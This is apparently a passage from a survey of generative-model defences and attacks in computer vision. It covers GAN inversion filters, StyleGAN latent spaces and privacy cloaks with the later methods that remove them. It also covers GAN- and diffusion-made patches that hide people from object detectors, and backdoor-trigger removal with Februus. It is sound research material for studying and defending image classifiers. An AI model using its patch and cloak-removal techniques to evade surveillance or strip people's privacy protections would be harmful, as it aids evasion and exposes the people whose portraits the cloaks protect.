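Lin and colleagues did not report accuracy under BPDA for CIFAR-10 and CelebA because the attack produced heavy, visible noise. They concluded that small perturbations cannot easily defeat InvGAN. The noise could equally mean that BPDA was unsuited to InvGAN, since BPDA treats the filter as returning its input and InvGAN changes CIFAR-10 images substantially. They did not try the attack that reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3 percent, which searches for a code that is misclassified along with its neighbours. InvGAN may be easier to attack that way because its fixed starting point removes the randomness of the restarts.

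### Classification by conditional inversion

A *conditional* generator takes a class label as well as a latent code, so a defender can ask it for a 4 or a 9. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* does without a separate classifier. It searches for the best match within each class and picks the class that comes closest:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_c \, \min_z \; \big( \|G(z, c) - x\|_2 - \beta \log P(z) \big)$$

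$P(z)$ is the probability of the code under the distribution used to sample codes during training, so the second term penalises unusual codes. Removing this term lowered accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 97.5 to 86.7 percent. The method is slow because it runs 200 steps from each of ten starts for each of the ten classes. That makes 20,000 steps per image, ten times as many as Defense-GAN usually needs. ImageNet, with a thousand classes, would require two million steps per image.

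Defense-GAN classifies only the generated image, which may not change when the input changes slightly. Here the score depends directly on the input, so an attacker gets a usable gradient. To turn a 4 into a 9, the attacker moves the image away from the closest generated 4 and towards the closest generated 9.

Suppose the generator's best 4 is at a distance of 2 from the input image, its best 9 is at a distance of 4, and the two generated images are 4 apart. If we ignore the penalty on codes and assume that the best matches stay the same, a perturbation of length 1.5 is enough to make the input equally close to both. If the generator reproduced the 4 exactly, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 2, so representation error reduces the safety margin.

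Mitra Alirezaei and Tolga Tasdizen, who proposed the method, tested it by attacking its own class scores, which makes their test more adaptive than MimicGAN's. The table gives accuracy in percent at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The black-box range covers two substitute models.

| Test | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| Black-box FGSM | 95.6 to 96.1 | 72.1 to 77.6 |
| White-box PGD | 85.8 | 36.9 |
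| White-box PGD on adversarial training | 92.0 | 71.7 |

White-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, which supports the claim that the gradients are usable. The low score on Fashion-MNIST contradicts the claim that the method is robust by construction. Even if a generator conditioned on the coat class produces only coats, it can still produce one that closely resembles an altered image of a shirt. The paper does not report averaging over the random starts, so a stronger attack might lower both of the method's white-box scores.

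### StyleGAN's latent spaces

These repairs dealt mostly with small pictures. For large, detailed faces, researchers turned to StyleGAN, which offers several places to insert a code. They differ in how much freedom they give the search:

- **W.** StyleGAN first converts the 512 random numbers in $z$ into another 512 numbers, $w$, and gives the same $w$ to every layer of the image-making network. The set of these codes is called W.
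- **W+.** The search may choose a different $w$ for each layer. A StyleGAN for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 18 such inputs, which makes 9,216 numbers.
- **F.** The search may also overwrite the output of an early layer, a coarse grid of image features, with values of its own.

*Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that early layers control pose, hairstyle and face shape, while later ones control finer details such as makeup. Researchers wanted F for images such as shifted or rotated faces. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (2021) found that W+ has no suitable code for these images, but the grid in F can represent them.

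The extra freedom makes reconstructions harder to edit. According to *Delving StyleGAN Inversion for Image Editing* (2022), W gives poor reconstructions that are easy to edit, and F gives the best reconstructions but the worst edits. The reason also matters to defenders, who don't need to edit images. Edits rely on what the generator learned in training, and this image prior constrains a code less when the code is far from those used in training. The weaker constraint also lets the code reproduce the input more faithfully.

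A simple containment argument explains the gain in fidelity. If $G_f$ stands for the later layers of a generator, every image that $G$ can make is also one that $G_f$ can make:

$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f)$$

An exact search over the larger set always comes at least as close to the input as an exact search over the smaller set. If the input contains an adversarial perturbation, the search comes closer to the perturbed image.

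A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image has about 3.1 million numbers. The formula for a flat range implies that 512 dimensions, as in W, would keep 0.016 percent of the energy of random noise, and the 9,216 dimensions of W+ would keep 0.29 percent. A 16 by 16 grid with 512 features at each position has 131,072 numbers, and a flat range with that many dimensions would keep about 4 percent. These figures don't apply to a perturbation that an attacker has chosen inside the range.

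Li, Zhou and colleagues made adversarial faces in W, W+ and F, and judged F the best compromise between looking natural and fooling unfamiliar face-recognition systems. F can therefore carry adversarial changes, but a larger space did not always do better, since W+ did worse than the smaller W on both counts. The experiment created attacks rather than filtering them, so it does not measure how much of a given perturbation each space preserves.

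A defender also has to choose restoration settings without knowing the attack. *Robust Unsupervised StyleGAN Image Restoration* (2023) notes that earlier StyleGAN methods for repairing photographs needed careful tuning for each kind and level of damage, and it proposes a three-phase search to avoid this tuning. Its benchmark uses ordinary damage with controllable strength, whereas an attacker can choose a kind of damage that the defender has not prepared for.

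### What generators leave out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured which objects GANs leave out. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the area each class covered. A generator of church scenes produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, they combined the differences into a single distance from real images, which was 428 for an older GAN, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by about 6. StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

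Bau and colleagues also reconstructed individual photographs, because a generator that produces an object too rarely may still be able to produce it. Gradient descent on the latent code failed with the 15 layers of Progressive GAN, so they trained an inverter layer by layer and searched for the input to $G_f$, the generator's later layers. Reconstructions of generated images were almost perfect. The full generator cannot produce anything that $G_f$ cannot, because all of its images are outputs of $G_f$.

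In the reconstructed photographs, the generator left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space as if they had never been there. General layout survived better. Some churches, for example, kept their large-scale shape but lost their architectural style. Given a dining table with a white cloth, a bedroom generator produced something like a bed with a white sheet.

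This is stronger evidence about the generator than earlier reconstruction tests, because the near-perfect results on generated images make a failed search less likely. It is still not proof, because the search penalised large departures from the inverter's guess, and a real photograph may need larger departures than a generated image.

There is less evidence about text. Bau and colleagues cite Creswell and Bharath, who found through inversion that a generator of written characters could not draw some strokes. A missing stroke can turn one character into another, which would matter on a speed-limit sign. Neither group measured how often projection makes text unreadable.

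Clean accuracy shows what these losses cost a classifier. Lin and colleagues measured it, in percent, on four datasets:

| Filter | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 92 | 95 | 97 |
| Defense-GAN | 98 | 81 | 44 | 89 |
| InvGAN | 99 | 88 | 66 | 93 |

GAN inversion preserves digits because they have few parts, and aligned faces because they share a layout. CIFAR-10 is more varied, with ten kinds of object in many poses and settings. On its clean images, InvGAN's better search recovered 22 of the 51 points of accuracy that Defense-GAN had lost, so a good part of that loss came from the search. Either the generator or search errors that remained caused the remaining 29-point loss. Despite this loss, InvGAN helped against FGSM attacks aimed at the classifier alone, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The attack cut accuracy to 16 percent with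 no filter and to 60 percent with InvGAN.

### The density a GAN learns

A GAN implies a *density* as well as a range. The density measures how likely the GAN is to produce each image. In principle this is more useful than the range alone, because a defender could reject improbable images or choose the class under which an image is most probable.

Friedman and Weiss (2025), in *How Useful is the Density Learned by GANs for Computer Vision?*, tested whether this works. Almost every real photograph lies slightly outside the range and so has zero density. To get around this, they treated each photograph as a generated image plus Gaussian noise:

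$$\log p(x) = \log \int p(x \mid z) \, p(z) \, dz$$

The integral sums over all the codes that could have produced something near $x$. It can't be computed exactly, so the paper estimates it by sampling, with the noise level set to the GAN's average reconstruction error. It tests older and newer GANs, including BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, on CIFAR-10, two ImageNet classes and a set of animal faces.

The GANs classified images about as well as a very weak method that gives each image the label of the training image with the most similar raw pixels. They were worse than guessing at detecting outliers, and tended to give higher densities to the outliers, which were plain single-colour pictures and photographs of house numbers, than to ordinary images.

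Friedman and Weiss trace this to local texture. They built a simple statistical model of separate 8-by-8-pixel patches, without modeling how the patches fit together. Its densities on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.96 with StyleGAN-XL's. Such a density mostly reflects how smooth the small regions of an image are, so a blank wall scores higher than a detailed photograph of a frog. A defender who used it to flag suspicious images would accept smooth ones regardless of their content.

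The classification result is also relevant to conditional inversion, because both methods pick the class whose generator best explains the image, although conditional inversion uses only the best code for each class instead of summing over all codes. The good scores on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence of performance on colour photographs.

The restoration test is stronger evidence against projection than the poor densities are, because projection needs only the generator's range. Friedman and Weiss used the compressed-sensing search of Bora and colleagues to restore CIFAR-10 images, each made of 3,072 numbers, from 1,000 measurements. StyleGAN-XL reached 18.1 decibels on its own training images, a typical error of about 32 brightness levels out of 255. It usually got the overall colours right but missed the main subject. A plain Gaussian model of the dataset reached 28.8 decibels, or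 about 9 levels.

StyleGAN-XL scored 32.3 decibels on pictures it had generated, so the search could produce good results. Its samples were the most realistic of all the GANs tested, but it restored training images less well than some much older GANs. Realistic samples therefore don't guarantee that a GAN's range contains a close match for a given photograph.

### Attacks on inversion itself

Making inversion fail also defeats any tool that depends on it. *UnGANable* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) does this to protect people from faked portraits. A forger using a GAN first inverts a photograph and then edits the code, for instance to add glasses. UnGANable adds faint noise, called a *cloak*, to a photograph before its owner posts it, so that the forger's search ends at the code of a different face.

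When the owner knows the forger's generator, the cloaked image $\hat x$ solves

$$\max_{\hat x} \; \kappa \, d\big(E(\hat x), z_x\big) + (1 - \kappa) \, d\big(F(\hat x), F(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat x - x\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

The code $z_x$ comes from inverting the original photograph. $E$ is an encoder that stands in for the forger's search, which is too long to differentiate. $F$ is an ordinary image-recognition network, $d$ measures how much two lists of numbers differ, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the terms. Li, Yu and colleagues designed five versions for owners with different amounts of knowledge about the forger. The most cautious versions drop the first term and use $F$ alone. Another version targets forgers who start their search from an encoder's guess. It pushes that guess towards zero, and searches that started from zero made almost no progress.

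They measured success by the *matching rate*, the share of reconstructions that a face-recognition program still assigns to the right person. On StyleGAN2's own faces, the matching rate for the version with full knowledge was 86 percent at the smallest noise limit and 15.6 percent at the largest. On real faces, versions with no knowledge of the forger's GAN lowered the rate to 7.2 percent for ordinary searches and 19.1 percent for searches that used an encoder. The noise changed a typical pixel value in these real photographs by about 5 of 255 levels.

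The real faces were the 200 in FFHQ that inverted best, which suggests that inversion often loses a person's identity even without a cloak. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested only searches over $z$ and left W, where inversion works better, for later work.

One of their side results counts against the off-range hypothesis, under which projection should ignore noise that a face generator cannot reproduce. When they added random Gaussian noise to drown out the cloak, the matching rate fell further, because such noise still changes which face the search settles on. An attacker could exploit this against a projection defence by steering the search to a different person's face, without finding any adversarial image in the generator's range.

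Running the search for longer and smoothing the picture both helped the forger, but only slightly in these tests. A later study found cloaks much easier to remove. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with a plain instruction such as "Denoise this image". They started with 500 StyleGAN2 faces and kept only those that UnGANable had protected successfully, so the matching rate without removal was zero. The rates after removal, at a noise limit of 0.06, were:

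| Removal method | Matching rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| DiffPure, a diffusion model without a text prompt | 48.3 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 63.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.3 |
| FLUX | 76.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.8 |

The editing models' figures are for the best of eight prompts, so they slightly overstate the models' performance. Simple smoothing did strikingly well, restoring most of the faces that the best model could restore, and it takes almost no computation. Li, Yu and colleagues had seen only a slight benefit from smoothing, but they tested it on real photographs, which are harder to invert than StyleGAN's own faces once the noise is gone. Pleimling and colleagues did not repeat the UnGANable test on real photographs, so it remains unclear how well the cloaks protect an actual portrait from these models.

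## Pretrained GANs as a constraint on optimised attacks, 2018 to 2026

A defender cleans an image by projection, which finds the closest image the generator can produce. An attacker can search the same latent space for any image that a classifier gets wrong, without having to match a particular one. The generator limits what the attacker can find, so the result tends to look like a flower or a dog instead of coloured noise.

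### Optimising pixels and optimising a code

An attack that optimises pixels directly treats each one as a separate variable, so nothing makes neighbouring pixels change together. The gradient can push one pixel brighter and the next darker, and over many steps these changes add up to a speckled, high-frequency pattern. Attackers often add a *total variation* penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. It smooths the pattern but doesn't turn it into a picture of anything.

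If the attacker optimises a latent code instead, the chain rule changes the gradient. For a score $s$ that the attacker wants to raise,

$$\nabla_z \, s(G(z)) = J_G(z)^\top \, \nabla_x s$$

where the matrix $J_G(z)$ lists how much each pixel changes with each latent number. One latent number changes many pixels together, perhaps by turning a head or widening a petal. The update keeps only the parts of the pixel gradient that fit such joint changes.

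In a two-pixel example, a single latent number brightens both pixels equally. If the pixel gradient is (3, −3), a pixel attack can raise the score by 0.6 by brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1. The latent gradient is 3 − 3 = 0, so the latent attack does nothing. If the pixel gradient is (3, −1), the latent gradient is 2. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 then raises the score by 0.2, half of what a pixel attack achieves with changes of the same size.

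*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) explains why an attacker can succeed despite this restriction. If the score is roughly linear in the latent code, small changes to all the latent numbers add up, just as small changes to all the pixels do. A code has far fewer numbers than an image, but each one can affect the whole image.

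### Unrestricted adversarial examples

The same paper, whose lead author had led the work on PixelDefend, drops the requirement that an adversarial image be close to an existing one. Let $o(x)$ be the label people would give an image $x$ and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. An *unrestricted adversarial example* is any image that people can recognise and for which $o(x) \neq f(x)$. Adversarial images made by small perturbations are a special case. An attacker could also manufacture a new stop sign, with a different font and size, that drivers recognise but a car's software misclassifies.

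With a small perturbation, the attacker can assume that the correct label stays the same. A picture made from scratch has no such guarantee, so Song and colleagues used a conditional GAN. To make a picture of class $y_s$ that the classifier labels $y_t$, they minimised

$$-\log f(y_t \mid x) + \lambda_1 R(z) - \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid x), \qquad x = G(z, y_s)$$

The first term rewards the wrong label. The second, $R(z)$, keeps the code near a random starting code, because otherwise every search for a class might end at the same picture. To compute it, Song and colleagues take the distance each latent number has moved from its starting value, subtract a small tolerance, set negative results to zero, and average. The third term rewards pictures that $c$, an auxiliary classifier trained with the GAN, still assigns to the intended class. The auxiliary classifier's agreement does not guarantee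 that a picture looks realistic to people, as *AT-GAN* (2019) objects, so Song and colleagues had five online workers label each image and used the majority vote.

GAN-generated images were tested against two MNIST classifiers with *certified* defences, meaning that a mathematical proof limits the damage from small perturbations. The proofs guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can fool one classifier on at most 35.0 percent of images and the other on at most 5.8 percent. The generated images all fooled the classifiers by design, so the attack's success rate was the share that people assigned to the intended class. This was 86.6 percent for the first classifier and 88.8 percent for the second, but only about half for the digit 1. The proofs remain valid because they cover only small changes to existing images.

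Adversarial training did not help much either. Against the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the best published perturbation attack succeeded 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the generated images. Letting the attacker also add pixel noise of up to 0.3 did not raise the success rate, which was 85.0 percent, so choosing the latent code was already enough.

A pixel attack can reach similar success rates if it is allowed to make larger changes, but then it becomes easy to spot. When people saw such an image next to an unaltered digit, they identified the attack 92.9 percent of the time for one certified classifier and 87.6 percent for the other. They identified the GAN-generated images 76.8 and 78.2 percent of the time, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

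### Patches that hide people from detectors

An *adversarial patch* is a visible pattern that covers part of a scene. The attacker can change it as much as they like within that area and print it on a T-shirt. Patches optimised directly in pixel space are usually garish. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), Hu, Kung and colleagues searched the latent spaces of BigGAN and StyleGAN2 for patches that would look like ordinary prints.

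An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box two probabilities, one that it contains any object and one for each class. Hu and colleagues pasted the patch onto people's clothing in photographs and minimised

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \max_j \big[ D^j_{\text{obj}}(I'_i) \, D^j_{\text{cls}}(I'_i) \big] + 0.1 \, L_{tv}$$

Here $I'_i$ is the $i$-th photograph with the patch, $j$ runs over the detector's boxes, $D_{\text{cls}}$ is the probability of "person", and $L_{tv}$ is the total variation penalty. The first term penalises the highest "person" probability in each photograph.

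They measured the damage by mean average precision (mAP), which reflects how well the detector finds the right objects and is 100 percent here if the patch changes nothing. A patch of random noise lowered mAP to between 73 and 79 percent on six detectors. BigGAN patches of a dog, each optimised against the detector it was tested on, lowered it to between 8.7 and 42.5 percent. However, one older patch, optimised in pixels against only one of the six detectors, did more damage to all six than any of the BigGAN patches.

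The restriction therefore has a price when the attacker has gradients. Without gradients it can be an advantage, as Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, found with an attacker who only receives the detector's outputs and confidence scores. They used an evolution strategy, which works much like the SPSA attack on PixelDefend:

1. Add $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the current code $z_t$.
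2. Generate a patch from each, paste it into the photographs, and record the loss $L_i$.
3. Move the code away from the directions that gave high losses:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^n L_i \, \epsilon_i$$

The loss has three terms: the detector's confidence that it has found people, total variation, and a term from an ordinary image classifier that rewards resemblance to a chosen class. On the Tiny-YOLOv4 detector, precision for people was 93.0 percent without an attack and 16.3 percent with the best evolved patch. An evolution strategy working on pixels, with the same limit of 110,000 queries, only lowered it to 77.9 percent. At most 110 trials per step can roughly estimate the slope over 120 latent numbers, but give very little information about the 196,608 colour values that Lapid and colleagues count in a patch. The smaller space was not enough by itself, since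 a random search for codes left precision at 67.1 percent.

### Robust Feature-Level Adversaries

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, wanted attacks that people could describe in words, so that a successful attack would reveal what a classifier had wrongly learned. They attacked a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with BigGAN. Instead of searching only for a new input code, they mainly optimised a change $\delta$ to the numbers that pass between BigGAN's inner layers. They inserted the resulting feature in three ways:

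- **Patch.** The generator makes a square picture, which replaces a sixteenth of a photograph.
- **Region.** The attacker takes a generated picture and replaces a square block of its inner activations. The remaining layers then draw the new feature as part of the scene.
- **Generalised patch.** The attacker compares the picture before and after a region attack, blurs the differences and cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most. This piece can have any shape and can go onto any photograph.

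The basic loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l} \, \big[ L_{\text{CE}}(C(A(x, \delta, t, l)), \, y_{\text{targ}}) \big] + L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $A$ builds the attacked image from a source image $x$, a random transformation $t$ such as a blur or rotation, and a random location $l$. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the classifier $C$ gives the target label $y_{\text{targ}}$ a high probability. Since the attacker does not choose $x$, $t$ or $l$, the feature has to work on many pictures.

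A simple way to make a classifier answer "pufferfish" is to paste in a pufferfish, which would reveal nothing. To make the feature look like something else, Casper and colleagues added three disguise terms to the total variation penalty:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 TV(p) + \lambda_2 L_D(p) + \lambda_3 H(C'(p)) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{CE}}(C'(p), \, y_{\text{targ}})$$

Here $p$ is the feature on its own, enlarged to the size of a full image, and $C'$ is a second classifier. $L_D$ is small when BigGAN's discriminator scores the feature as real. The entropy $H$ is small when $C'$ is confident about any one class. The last term is subtracted, so the objective is smaller when $C'$ gives the target class a low probability. The optimisation determines which class the feature is disguised as, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

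The disguises are not perfect. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane when enlarged, but its colours and patterning resemble a pufferfish's and may stand out more than the crane when the patch is small. If so, the classifier's answer is less of a mistake.

### What the generator added

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method to find which parts mattered. One kept the disguise terms but optimised pixels instead of the generator's activations. Another optimised pixels without the disguise terms, which is the standard pixel-level patch attack. For each version they collected 250 disguised attacks with random target classes, counting an attack as disguised if the classifier did not give the patch the target label when shown the patch alone. They then averaged the classifier's confidence in the target class over 100 source images per attack.

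The standard pixel attack was the weakest of the seven. This is surprising, because a pixel search can also produce any patch that BigGAN can draw, and pixel-made patches had beaten BigGAN's against object detectors. The disguise requirement may explain the difference. The classifier probably assigns a strong pixel patch to the target class even when the patch is shown alone, and the comparison excludes such patches.

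The full method and the version without the discriminator term produced the most realistic patches, with another classifier's confidence used as a proxy for human judgement. Both used the generator, so it apparently contributed more to realism than the discriminator did. All seven versions started from generated pictures, so some of the pixel patches slightly resembled real objects, but the pixel patches still contained more high-frequency patterns and fewer coherent objects.

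The features also worked when printed. Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of another 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The average confidence in the target class was 31 percent, more than half of what the patches had achieved digitally. By comparison, pasting small photographs of the target class into digital images had produced an average of only 0.24 percent.

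### The traffic-light test

A patch may look like coloured balls but fool the classifier through a faint texture that people overlook. A *copy/paste attack* tests for this by replacing the generated feature with a photograph of a real object that looks similar. Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's output changed from "bee" at 55 percent confidence to "fly" at 97 percent.

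Nobody had optimised the traffic light's pixels, so the recognisable feature must have been enough to cause the error, at least in this picture. The result also depends on the combination of objects, since the search for "fly" found different features when the source images were traffic lights instead of bees. An older technique, which draws whatever most strongly activates the classifier's "fly" output, ignores the source image and so showed little sign of traffic lights.

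However, the team selected these examples. For most pairs of classes, they tried up to ten natural objects, and they displayed the six most affected of 50 source images. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. It shows that such errors exist and that generated features can help people find them, but it does not show how often a suggested object works. Researchers later used similar generated features to search for planted backdoors.

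### How a search leaves realistic pictures behind

Changing a generator's inner activations loosens the constraint. In the toy generator with the L-shaped range, no code brightens both pixels, but an attacker who can change the layer's two outputs directly can set both to 1 and get the image (1, 1), which is outside the L. In BigGAN, the later layers still turn the altered activations into learned shapes and textures, but the picture may lie outside the full generator's range, which projection onto that range would have prevented. Pasting a patch into a photograph loosens the constraint further, since no generator has to be able to produce the combined scene.

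A search over ordinary codes can also produce unrealistic images while staying within the generator's range. BigGAN's training codes are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so their entries almost never exceed 5 in size. Hu and colleagues clipped each entry to prevent unrealistic patches, but usually set the limit at 50. Lapid and colleagues used 10. Both limits allow codes far from any used in training, which may not produce realistic pictures. The evolved patches often became highly abstract, so Lapid's team added the classifier term.

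Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, documented several such failures. Patches from a DCGAN trained on flowers grew darker with every round of optimisation. A BigGAN daisy turned completely black but kept the detector from finding a person next to it. Mixing random values into the patch during optimisation turned the DCGAN's flowers into something like noise, though it kept BigGAN's daisies visible on a black background. Randomly varying brightness, contrast and noise worked better, and gave the daisies a background like a field.

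That remedy sometimes failed when one patch had to work on many photographs, and the DCGAN's flower became unrecognisable. Precision for people was 80.3 percent without a patch and 55.2 percent with a plain black square, so part of the drop comes from covering up the scene. The DCGAN's flower lowered precision to 41.2 percent. Two BigGAN daisies, which looked the most natural, lowered it to 39.3 and 32.0 percent, and a patch optimised directly in pixels lowered it to 28.4 percent.

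### Diffusion models as the constraint

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text by removing noise in steps. The method starts with a generated picture, such as one of a dog. Each round adds noise about halfway to pure static, removes it in three steps guided by the word "dog", and uses the detector's gradient to adjust the picture's latent code. The results resembled earlier GAN patches when little noise was added, and the gradient vanished when there was too much.

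The table gives mAP in percent, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack. The attackers optimised the GAN and diffusion patches against the detector in each row, but optimised the pixel patch only against YOLOv2. The GAN figures are from Hu and colleagues, and the others are from Lin and colleagues.

| Detector | Pixel patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
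| YOLOv3 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 28.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.9 | 22.6 | 14.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.3 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4 | 42.5 | 37.8 |

Diffusion patches outperformed GAN patches on every detector they were optimised against, sometimes only slightly, but they did not transfer better to other detectors. When both were optimised against YOLOv4-tiny and tested on nine other detectors, the GAN patch reduced average mAP to 37.0 percent and the diffusion patch reduced it to 38.4 percent.

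Diffusion patches have a larger advantage over GAN patches in appearance, but it is harder to measure. Lin and colleagues surveyed 114 people, who called the diffusion patches natural in 69 percent of votes and the GAN patches in 14 percent. Lapid and colleagues surveyed 40 people on a different scale, and patches from the same GAN method averaged 60 percent, with individual patches between 25 and 100. Such scores evidently depend a lot on which patches the researchers show, and each team's own patches scored highest. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also reports more natural patches of competitive strength.

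Natural-looking patches are still less effective than unrestricted ones when a diffusion model generates them. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) attacks systems that match pictures of the same person from different cameras. It adds a learned change to a diffusion model's latent code just before the final decoder, much as Casper's team changed BigGAN's activations. On the model used to make the attack, mAP fell from 90 percent to 0.4 percent with an unrestricted patch and to 5 percent with a natural-looking one. On a model not used to make the attack, it fell from 72 percent to 0.4 percent with the unrestricted patch and to 43 percent with the natural-looking one.

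### What is left for a filter to remove

If an attacker makes a patch with the same generator that a defender uses for projection, the patch is already in that generator's range, and an exact search returns it unchanged. The traffic light is even harder to filter because it is an ordinary object in a photograph. A filter that removed traffic lights would also damage pictures of streets. Projection might delete one by accident, as generators trained on churches deleted people and fences, but it would then delete harmless objects too.

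Lin and colleagues also tested a different kind of filter, Segment and Complete (SAC), on all three kinds of patch. SAC uses a network trained to locate patches so that the detector can ignore them. With SAC in front of YOLOv2, mAP rose by 21.9 points to 24.5 percent under the pixel patch and by 4.3 points to 16.3 percent under the GAN patch. It stayed at 11.6 percent under the diffusion patch. The GAN and diffusion patches therefore reduced mAP less than the pixel patch did without SAC, but more with it.

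SAC was trained on noisy patches, however, so its failure does not show that natural ones cannot be detected. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 attacks. They concluded that natural patches are difficult to defend against because their distribution differs, not because of high frequencies. Training existing defences on a more varied collection of patches improved precision by about 15 points. Casper and colleagues found that training on their own attacks raised accuracy by an average of 42 points in tests with five pairs of similar classes. But both remedies need examples of the attack, and projection was attractive partly because it did not.

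Generative models can still help to locate patches. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet was the best defence on average. It uses a generative model to find regions that differ from clean images, and it raised precision in detecting people from 30.7 to 76.5 percent, averaged over many kinds of patch. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, reached 56.2 percent. Attacks designed for a particular defence got past many of the 11 defences tested, though complex or randomised ones held up relatively well. Defense-GAN was also complex and randomised, and it held up only until someone found a better attack.

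## Removing backdoor triggers from images, 2019 to 2026

A backdoor trigger can look like an adversarial patch, but the attacker does not need to compute it from the classifier, because training on poisoned data makes the classifier respond to it. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe point out in *Februus* (2019) that the attacker chooses the trigger's shape, size and content independently of the model, usually before seeing the image that will carry it.

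A backdoor trigger need not be faint. Doan and colleagues tested an 8 by 8 pixel flower on 32 by 32 pixel images, where it covers a sixteenth of the image. Such a trigger looks the same and sits in the same place on every image, so a defender may be able to find it and cut it out, which is impossible with an adversarial perturbation spread over every pixel. But a trigger may also survive damage better than a perturbation. A perturbation often moves an image only just across a decision boundary, so a slight change can undo it. A backdoored classifier has learned its trigger from many images, so a distorted remnant may still activate the backdoor.

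Projecting the whole image should erase a trigger that the generator cannot produce, but it can also damage the rest of the picture. Suppose a generator can produce only plain grey squares of 16 pixels. If the clean image has a brightness of 0.2 everywhere and the trigger turns four pixels white, the closest plain square has a brightness of 0.4, the average of all 16 values. The trigger is gone, but the result is twice as bright as the clean image. A real generator can produce more varied images, but its search also minimises the squared error over all pixels, and a high-contrast sticker contributes a lot to that error.

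A generator trained on clean photographs should erase a coloured square, a bright corner pixel or a blended layer of random noise, but it may reproduce glasses, a hat or evening light.

### Februus: cutting the trigger out

With Februus, it matters much less what the generator can draw, because the defence removes the suspicious region first:

1. Run the classifier on the image, and use a method called Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the decision.
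2. Scale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and cover everything above a threshold with a grey box.
3. Fill the hole with a GAN trained for *inpainting*, which means completing a picture from its surroundings.
4. Run the classifier again on the repaired image.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps $a_i$ of the classifier's last convolutional layer, coarse grids that record where in the image different features appear. For the predicted class $c$, with score $y^c$, the heatmap is

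$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^c \, a_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k,l} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}}$$

The weight $\alpha_i^c$ is the effect of map $a_i$ on the score, averaged over the map's $Z$ positions, and the ReLU keeps only regions that raise the score. A trigger has to dominate the decision whatever else is in the image, so it should be the region with the highest values in the heatmap.

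The inpainting GAN takes a damaged image as its input instead of a latent code. Doan and colleagues trained it on unlabelled clean images from the same task, with grey boxes of random size and position added. One discriminator scores the whole image and another scores only the filled region. Leaving the removed region grey would have lowered accuracy by as much as 10 percent. Doan and colleagues set the threshold separately for each task, removing as much of the image as they could while losing less than two points of accuracy on held-out images.

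They poisoned 10 percent of each training set. Without a defence, every attack succeeded on 100 percent of triggered images. The values in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success after Februus | Clean-image accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on repaired triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flower | 0.25 | 90.79, 90.18 | 90.08 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | Post-it note | 0.00 | 96.78, 95.13 | 96.64 |
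| Belgian traffic signs (BTSR) | Flower | 0.12 | 97.04, 95.60 | 96.98 |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | Tattoo or flag badge | 0.00 | 91.86, 91.79 | 91.78 |

On traffic signs, the classifier did better on repaired triggered images than on clean images put through the same process. The heatmap presumably marks the sticker on a triggered sign, but on a clean sign it marks a part that the classifier needs.

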